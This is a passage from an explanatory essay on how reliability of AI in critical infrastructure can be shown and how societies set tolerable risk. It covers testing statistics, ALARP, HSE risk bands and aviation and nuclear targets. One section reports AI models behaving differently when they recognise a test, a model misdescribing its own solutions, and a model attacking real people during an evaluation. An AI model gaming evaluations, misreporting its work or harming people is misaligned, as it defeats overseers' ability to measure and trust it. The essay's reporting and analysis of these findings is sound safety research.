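For this to equal 10^-9 when t is 10, λ must be about 10^-10 per hour. The average wait for a failure is the reciprocal, 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years. Measuring the rate well would take even longer, because one failure gives only a crude estimate. Butler and Finelli also note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

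Engineers fix a program when it fails, and it becomes more reliable. Statisticians have tried to use this improvement to predict how reliable the latest version is, using reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the removal of one bug to 0.0008 after the removal of six. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs for a system that handles ten inputs a second to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The equivalent figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

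Slower systems are much easier to test. If a system makes only one decision a day, and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the same target requires about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million years. This could help with a tool that plans a power grid's switching a day ahead. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more computation for each decision, and someone has to check whether each answer was right. Simulated grids can also be inaccurate.

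### The rule of three

Testing can provide evidence that a system meets a less demanding target, such as less than one failure in a million hours. Suppose engineers run the system for T hours and see no failures. If the true failure rate were λ per hour, the probability of this result would be e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT is 3. Engineers can therefore reject any rate above 3/T with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

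In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the requirement for a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour as 3 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 million at 99 per cent. The table shows how quickly the 95 per cent requirement grows as the target becomes stricter.

| Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
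|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-10 | 30 billion | 3.4 million years | 342 years |

The last row uses Butler and Finelli's target. With 10,000 copies, the test takes 342 years. Butler and Finelli gave 114 years because they calculated the average wait for one failure, while the rule of three requires a run without failures that is three times as long.

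Testing can sometimes establish a failure rate of one in a million hours, so people who say it can never establish anything about rare failures are overstating the problem. Whether that rate is low enough depends partly on how many systems are in use. A single system would fail about once in 114 years, but if 10,000 such systems are in use across a country, one of them will fail about every 100 hours.

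Engineers can also combine testing with other evidence, an approach Ladkin and Littlewood mention in their survey of earlier work. Suppose a proof and a careful review persuade experts that a program has a 90 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults. It then runs for a million hours without failing. A faulty program that failed often would probably have failed by now, while one that fails very rarely is unlikely to fail in the next hour. Even with the worst possible failure rate in between, the probability of a failure in the next hour is less than one in 24 million. The rule of three alone could only put the rate below three in a million per hour.

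This large gain depends entirely on the 90 per cent figure. An expert could reasonably reach such a figure for a short program with a machine-checked proof. It is hard to see how anyone could do so for a large language model, because nobody expects one to be free of faults.

### Twelve days in July

These calculations assume that the software stays the same, that the tests represent future use and that somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the record, not merely similar.

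For example, software may have a maintenance mode in which it does not do its normal job, and which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The records of ordinary operation contain no such cases, because the supplier has no reason to include them. A new customer then uses the software in a plant where this combination sometimes occurs. If it occurs once every 10,000 hours, the software will fail at least that often, a hundred times the target rate of one failure per million hours, and its flawless record would give no warning of this.

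In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer had tried to keep some software from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Running it for millions of hours in places with good reception would not have revealed the dependence.

Conditions are never identical from one year to the next, and how much difference engineers can tolerate depends on their target. If they want to show that a system fails less than once in 100 hours, an unusual situation that comes up once in 10,000 hours hardly matters. If the target is one failure in a million hours, failures in that situation alone could make the system miss it.

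This is also why the 12.5 days in the table could mislead. Ten thousand copies of a grid controller could complete their 3 million hours in July without encountering a winter storm, whereas a single copy running for 342 years would go through hundreds of winters. If the 10,000 copies all received the same data, they would in effect have repeated one test 10,000 times. The rule of three assumes that the hours are equally informative in both cases, and engineers have to make sure that they are.

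AI makes it harder to keep the software unchanged. Developers replace their models every few months, and retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero with each new version. A utility can avoid this by keeping one version and testing it thoroughly, but it then misses later improvements, including fixes for known faults.

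It is also harder to test AI systems under representative conditions. A pressure controller may receive a dozen measurements, each within a known range. An AI assistant that reads operators' messages, maintenance reports and weather bulletins can receive far more varied inputs, and future ones may resemble nothing in the test. Failures can also be harder to recognize. If operators reject a switching plan in favor of a plausible but worse one, it's possible that nobody will ever find out.

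### Models that recognize a test

Software, unlike a steel rod, can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to limit their pollution properly only during the test. Large AI models can now pick up signs of a test without anyone programming them to.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that help people catch harmful behaviour by AI are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs, according to a Chinese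 news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those runs, because a model could suspect a test and carry on as it would have otherwise. A reader interpreting the figure would also want to know how often the same model raises the possibility of a test during ordinary work. If it nearly always did, its suspicion would do little to distinguish tests from real use.

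Some evidence suggests that an AI model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

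This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result is right, an evaluator who always included the sentence would have underestimated how often the model cheats without it by a factor of about five. More tests of the same kind would only have measured the 7 per cent more precisely. Behaviour can also change a lot from one version to the next, so an evaluator who had established that Fable 5.1 behaved much the same with and without the sentence could not have assumed the same of Fable 5.2.

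On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders had made mistakes in the few cases of cheating they recorded. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

Anthropic has measured test awareness with tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by the model. The share for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how these choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse. The complaint is fair, because an engineer needs to know the direction and size of the error to correct a test result.

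Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

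All these findings are about large general-purpose models. A load forecaster that receives only temperatures and past demand has very little information with which to distinguish a test from normal operation. A utility would face this problem mainly if it gave a general-purpose model a role in the control room.

### Reasons for a rating of "low"

Since nobody can prove that such models are safe or test them for long enough, developers have begun to publish written arguments that combine many kinds of evidence, including experience in use. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. METR based its confidence partly on the fact that people had been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss this kind of failure-free record. A few weeks of use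 can include a vast number of conversations if the model is widely used, so the record is good evidence against frequent and visible harms, but much weaker evidence about rare situations or harms that nobody would have noticed.

Anthropic published a broader risk report in August. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its argument, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

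In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The criticism is serious because a method that would produce the same result whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence that it is low.

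The review has limitations too. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

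Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. An argument from limited ability can be strong, but it has to be made again for each new model, and Anthropic warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The argument holds longer for a controller that can only move three valves, though it would have to be made again if someone connected the controller to another valve.

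## How do societies decide how much remaining risk to accept?

METR's reviewers could agree that a risk was low without deciding whether it was low enough to accept. They could not have settled that second question from an estimate of the risk alone, even a perfect one. Courts and regulators have had to settle it for factories, power stations and aircraft, and they have written down several numbers that engineers still use. Psychologists have studied which risks people put up with, and philosophers have asked whether putting up with a risk makes it acceptable.

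### The benzene case

Manufacturers use benzene to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. Workers who breathe a lot of it for years can develop leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency for workplace safety, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence that anyone got leukaemia at 10 parts per million, and relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, it assumed that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage while staying in business.

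Industry groups challenged the new limit, and the case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, reached the US Supreme Court in 1980. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on running costs in the first year and $34 million in each later year to reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. The initial cost would be $1,390 per worker in rubber manufacturing, but $82,000 for each of 300 workers at refineries that produced benzene.

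The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, but only for a plurality, because the five did not agree on their reasons. Stevens reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to set standards needed for safe workplaces, so OSHA first had to find that the workplaces were unsafe. He wrote that "safe" "is not the equivalent of 'risk-free'", and noted that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. In his view, a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm.

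Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal. OSHA would have to draw its own line between the two. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It could make cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty, but it could not leave industry to prove that benzene was safe.

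In his dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed to another sentence in the same statute, which told OSHA to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee would suffer material impairment of health even after a working lifetime of exposure. He saw scientific uncertainty as the main difficulty. Leukaemia can appear from two to more than twenty years after exposure to benzene, and few employers had measured how much of it their workers had been breathing, so good data on low doses would not exist for a long time. If OSHA had to wait for the data, workers would bear the risk in the meantime. Marshall also argued that facts can at most describe a risk, and that whether it is tolerable is partly a matter of policy.

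Stevens was right that "safe" can't mean free of all risk. No workplace would qualify, and OSHA could not use the word to decide which dangers to tackle first. But it doesn't follow that workers should bear the burden of the uncertainty. An industry witness had estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or one per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. OSHA thought the data too poor for any such estimate, but made one after losing the case. It estimated that a career of exposure to 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because many workers in the witness's calculation breathed far less than 10 parts per million. Even so, OSHA's later figure suggests that Marshall had good reason to worry. OSHA imposed the limit of 1 part per million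 in 1987.

### Gross disproportion

Three decades earlier, British judges had instead put the burden of proof on the mine owner. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against the Board because it had not weighed the cost of securing this particular road against the danger.

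Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is the origin of the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard.

Suppose 20 workers at a waterworks each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by a certain machine, and a guard would halve that risk. The guard would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.02 over its 20-year working life. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. A guard that costs £30,000 is plainly required. One that costs £60,000 is probably also required, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £1 million, or 25 times the benefit, the employer could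 very likely refuse to install it.

In guidance for its inspectors, HSE doesn't specify exactly which ratio counts as gross, but it holds that the ratio should rise with the risk, so that employers give more weight to safety where the danger is greater. It also tells inspectors to ignore whether a firm can afford a measure, since otherwise a struggling firm could expose its workers to more danger than a rich one. If several options pass the test, the employer has to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

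A safety measure can also move a risk from one person to another. Builders sometimes attach a sloping platform to a scaffold to catch tools that could fall on pedestrians, but a scaffolder may fall while putting it up. HSE wants the employer to control both risks, and to leave the platform off if the scaffolders would still be in more danger than the pedestrians it protects. Under the same standard, an old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safety device to an existing plant usually costs more than designing it in from the start.

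Inspectors rarely do calculations like those for the guard. They mostly compare what an employer does with established good practice, assuming that somebody weighed the costs and risks when the practice was set. This saves a great deal of work with familiar equipment such as ladders and lathes. A new technology has no established practice, so its users have to weigh the risks and costs themselves.

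### Three bands

The ALARP test by itself sets no upper limit on risk, so if a safety measure were expensive enough, an employer could pass the test and still leave workers in extreme danger. British regulators therefore combine it with numerical bands, which were first used for nuclear power. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that they should be based on public opinion. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) followed, and it distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

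HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to work hazards in general. The table shows the boundaries from the 2001 document beside the comparisons from the nuclear document, which HSE revised in 1992.

| Risk of death per year | Comparable danger | British guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining | Upper limit for workers |
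| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Upper limit for the public |
| 1 in 1 million | Gas fires and explosions at home | Broadly acceptable at or below this level |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | |

Above the upper limit, HSE would normally rule out an activity whatever its benefits. Below one in a million, it usually asks for nothing more, although employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. In the wide band between, employers have to reduce the risk until it is ALARP. The industry witness estimated that benzene killed about one worker in 90,000 a year, which falls in this middle band. A British inspector would therefore have asked what a lower exposure would cost, whereas Stevens did not reach the question of cost because OSHA had not shown that the risk was significant.

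HSE built the framework from three simpler approaches, each with a weakness when used alone. A fixed limit on risk gives everyone the same protection, but regulators who rely on it tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem, but could expose a few people to serious danger for the convenience of many. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would hold furniture workshops to the same standard of cleanliness as medicine factories. HSE uses the fixed limit at the top, weighs costs against benefits below it, and expects good practice throughout.

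The numbers are guidelines, not law, and HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died in an accident at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000. Averages can also hide much higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one member of the British public in 1.5 million each year, a risk in the lowest band. HSE nevertheless took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, were at much greater risk than average.

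### Fifty deaths in one accident

Individual risk can also look reassuring when a disaster is possible. A chemical works with 10,000 neighbours might have a one in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of them at random. Each neighbour would have a one in 200 chance of dying if the accident happened, so the yearly risk to any one of them is one in a million. By the table, this is broadly acceptable. But HSE has a separate limit for societal risk, the risk of one event harming many people. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year, so this works is right at the limit.

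HSE's reason is that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A critic could answer that ten people die either way, and that paying extra to prevent the large accident may lead to more deaths overall. This objection is serious if only deaths matter. However, a large accident can also overwhelm hospitals, wreck a community and destroy trust in the people who were supposed to prevent it. These additional harms justify giving large accidents some extra weight, but they do not determine how much.

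HSE based the limit on an earlier judgement by British ministers about the oil and chemical installations around Canvey Island, on the Thames. The government had studied the risks there, Parliament had discussed the reports, and the operators had made improvements. Ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The limit also applies to each site separately, so a country with a hundred sites, each exactly at the limit, could expect such an accident about once every fifty years.

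HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises planners against most housing where a hypothetical resident's risk of death would be above ten in a million per year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. A stricter limit costs less to apply to new housing because planners can refuse permission instead of moving people or rebuilding a plant.

### Airliners and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and European regulators require any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) or less per flight hour. The American rule, which the FAA revised in 2024, does not include this number. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

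The European guidance traces the number to the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident in 10 million hours from all the systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

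The target of one in a billion per hour applies to each way of failing catastrophically, not to the whole aircraft. If airliners had 100 such ways of failing, each exactly at the target, an industry that flew 10 million hours a year would still expect one such accident a year. Butler and Finelli's calculations imply that nobody can demonstrate so low a figure by testing alone, so engineers rely heavily on analysis of the design. The target is looser for small aircraft. In 2011 the FAA's guidance for the smallest single-engine aeroplanes allowed each catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of up to one in a million per hour, a thousand times the figure for airliners. Fewer people die when a small aeroplane crashes, and its owners could not afford an airliner's equipment.

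In its 1986 safety goals, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, compared the risks from reactors with the other risks in people's lives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the time, this meant a yearly risk of about one in 2 million for prompt death and about one in 500,000 for fatal cancer. The NRC used these figures to guide its regulation but did not require each plant to prove that it met them.

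The European calculation starts from the accident record of older aircraft, and the NRC's starts from the existing toll of accidents and cancer. HSE based its limit for multiple deaths on what ministers tolerated at Canvey Island. All three therefore use the risks people already live with as a guide to how much risk they should accept.

### Reading standards from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between risks and benefits, so accident statistics would reveal what people accept. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking and flying, and for hazards such as electric power. Starr measured the benefit of activities people choose by what an average participant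 spent on them, and the benefit of the rest by how much they contributed to a person's income.

Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. When Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked the data in 1975, they found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions behind them. A deeper problem with the method is that a person can run a risk without accepting it. Many smokers began before anyone told them about lung cancer, and a commuter may drive only because there is no bus.

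Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses in Eugene, Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The participants judged the risks and benefits to society, then said how many times safer each activity or technology would have to be to become acceptable, or how many times riskier it could be and remain acceptable.

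The participants thought most existing risks were too high, which is strong evidence against Starr's assumption that people have accepted current risks. Fischhoff and colleagues also found little relation between how risky participants thought an activity was and how much benefit they saw in it. But participants did consider higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities and for voluntary ones, as Starr had claimed. They also considered higher levels acceptable when the risks were familiar, well understood, immediate in their effects or under the control of the person exposed. Seventy-six civic-minded people from one Oregon town are not a nationally representative sample, so the pattern in their answers matters more than the particular levels they chose.

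Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported on larger studies of the same kind, including one of 81 hazards. The many characteristics that people cared about fell into two groups, and those within each group tended to vary together. Slovic called the first group dread, which is high when people feel that they have no control, that the hazard could kill many at once, or that its risks and benefits are unfairly shared. The second was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

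Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked electric power from other sources 18th and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 9th and 7th. Experts judged risk mainly by deaths per year. Laypeople's idea of risk included matters that a count of deaths leaves out, such as fairness and the chance of catastrophe, so Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply ignorant.

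Some of these factors are better guides for a regulator than others. There is reason to control a hazard more strictly if it could kill thousands at once or if it endangers people who gain nothing from it, regardless of how people feel about it. Unfamiliarity is at best a sign that the risk estimates may be wrong, and it should count for less as evidence accumulates. A regulator who followed public dread alone would neglect hazards that kill people but cause little fear. HSE noted in its nuclear document that people seem more willing to tolerate sudden death from electricity at home, which then killed about 40 people a year in Britain, than a more insidious danger such as poisoning.

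### Who bears it, who gains and who agreed

Surveys improve on accident statistics, but they still measure only what people think of a risk. Behnam Taebi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, separates social acceptance from ethical acceptability in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017). Social acceptance means that a community accepts or tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability depends on moral considerations that the community may have overlooked, such as who bears the risk, who benefits and who was able to consent.

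Taebi's main example is a repository where several countries would bury their nuclear waste. If the citizens of one country vote to host it in return for a large payment, the project has social acceptance. But the waste will remain dangerous for many thousands of years, and the future generations living above it have no vote and may receive none of the money. If the host country is much poorer than the others, its choice may also not have been entirely free.

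Taebi thinks philosophers should not settle such matters alone, because an ethical analysis that ignores the views of the people affected lacks facts it needs, including what those people value. Taebi proposes using the philosopher John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general moral principles and relevant background theories, and revise whichever seems weakest until all of them fit together. The method makes it harder to overlook future generations, but two groups could each reach a consistent position and still disagree.

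HSE's limits partly reflect the same concerns. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, who are at least paid for dangerous work. Members of the public have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE's nuclear document gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people just below it while others further away share the benefits. The limit for multiple deaths is harder to defend on these grounds, because at Canvey Island ministers tolerated a risk to local residents for the sake of fuel that the whole country used.

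Societies can rarely leave infrastructure risks to individual consent, because a household cannot easily refuse the local dam or negotiate its own level of safety with the water company. HSE concludes that societies have to decide on such risks as they decide on other large benefits and drawbacks, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. This is reasonable, but a majority can still vote to impose a danger on a minority. An upper limit on the risk to any one person is useful partly because it protects people who are outvoted.

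The nuclear industry objects to treating imposed risks so differently. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association sees a "double standard" when governments regulate even the smallest planned doses of radiation from human activities but leave doses from food, the environment and airline flights uncontrolled. A given dose does the same damage whatever its source, which supports the industry's objection. But passengers choose to fly and get a journey in return, and nobody can do much about natural radiation from the ground. People living near a nuclear plant may not have chosen it or gained much from it. That can justify a stricter limit for the plant, but it hardly justifies unlimited spending to remove a tiny dose.

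### When refusing a risk costs lives

Refusing a risk can also kill people. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that the same things usually bring both safety and danger, so a ban removes the protection along with the hazard. He also argued that people learn to make things safer largely by trying them and making small mistakes, which they can't do if everything must be known to be harmless first. Finally, richer societies tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes a society poorer may cause deaths that nobody connects with the rule.

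HSE estimates that electricity exposes people to a risk of death of around one in a million per year, but it saves many more lives by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. In the benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist quoted a federal commission's observation that employers have finite resources, so unlimited spending on one hazard leaves them less able to deal with others that may threaten life. If the industry witness was right, the yearly running costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented, enough for a hospital to have saved many people.

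But the money was not going to go to a hospital. When a company spends less on safety, the savings may go to its shareholders instead of saving lives elsewhere. The people who gain from a risk are also not always the people it kills. And the cost of each death prevented depends on the estimate of risk, so it would have been far lower if OSHA's later estimate was closer to the truth.

Learning from mistakes also works only if people notice the mistakes in time and survive them. Leukaemia may appear twenty years after the exposure that caused it, by which time thousands more workers may have breathed the same air. Engineers learn a great deal when a large dam fails, but no society would choose to let one fail for that reason. Wildavsky accepted that people should guard in advance against dangers they understand well, but wanted them to rely more on recovering from surprises when they don't.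 This advice suits small, reversible surprises much better than disasters. The counterargument shows that refusing a risk needs a justification just as accepting one does, but it doesn't show that people should accept any particular risk.

Governments are now having this argument over nuclear power. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), led by the economist John Fingleton, blamed the erosion of the ALARP principle for steady increases in the cost of nuclear facilities. It called for the government, not individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk. In the UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed that the industry had become too cautious and argued that delay also does harm, because nuclear power helps to limit climate change. They pointed to a target of 0.02 millisieverts (a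 unit of radiation dose) for the public's exposure from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 130 times as much from all sources, 2.6 millisieverts a year.

The government left HSE's bands and the legal dose limits unchanged, but asked an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply the bands. It also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for that industry. In *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon welcomed the taskforce's recommendation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. That change could decide the case of the £60,000 guard at the waterworks. An employer who has to show gross disproportion would probably have to buy the guard, while one who has to show only that the cost outweighs the benefit might not.

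The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts part of the criticism and knows of cases in which industry or regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that led to disproportionate results. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers are more worried about the remedy. Their paper, *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, warns that describing caution as inefficiency may shift the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It also warns that political direction could weaken a regulator whose independence is meant to protect safety decisions from economic pressure. Both concerns are reasonable. A precaution that reduces nobody's risk is wasteful, but many precautions reduce a risk slightly, and whether those are wasteful depends on the baseline.

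The changes are running late. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear safety. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

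The NRC has proposed a larger change in the United States. It wants to drop the fifty-year-old rule that operators keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", but leave the maximum doses unchanged (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The health physicist Emily Caffrey calls the old rule a fair idea that in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures, because people disagreed about what was reasonable (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

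In British terms, the NRC would keep the upper limit but remove the general duty to reduce risks below it. It proposes replacing that duty with a "graded approach" that would still require facilities to take certain actions. If those actions do not include cheap improvements, a hospital could decide against a simple shield that would halve its staff's exposure, as long as everyone stayed below the maximum dose.

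## Why does an AI error do more harm inside critical infrastructure?

HSE's limit on accidents that kill fifty or more people applies to each industrial site separately. This makes sense for chemical works, where a leak at one rarely causes a leak at another, but less sense for power stations, waterworks and telephone networks, which depend on one another and may come to depend on the same few AI models. An error that begins at one site can then cause harm at many others.

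*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares a bank with a utility. If an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert. If the AI that controls a power grid or a waterworks fails, whole towns may lose their electricity or water. The comparison is a little unfair to banks, since a bank's AI could also freeze the payments of millions of people, but it is right in general that the harm from an error depends heavily on what the AI is connected to.

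### More people behind each decision

Suppose an AI system misreads one measurement in 10,000. In a supermarket's stock system, a misreading might put too many tins of soup on the shelves. In a water treatment works that supplies half a million people, it might set the wrong dose of chlorine. The error is equally likely in both places, but its consequences are far more severe at the treatment works.

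Customers of a waterworks also have few alternatives. If a supermarket runs out of soup, people can go to another one, but hardly any house has a second water main. The harm also grows with time, since most households can manage without water for an hour but not for a week. If the electricity fails, other services fail too, because water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries and petrol stations cannot pump fuel.

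Pendleton and colleagues think infrastructure operators are repeating an old mistake. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Now operators are starting to rely on AI for their core work before anyone fully understands the risks. The history shows that utilities can adopt a technology faster than they learn to protect it, but we can't infer from it how often AI will fail. Many errors inside a utility will do no harm, for example when a safety limit blocks a bad command.

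### Failures that travel

A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in the systems that depend on it. Power and communications networks are the standard example, because power stations are controlled through communications networks and communications equipment needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models such a pair mathematically.

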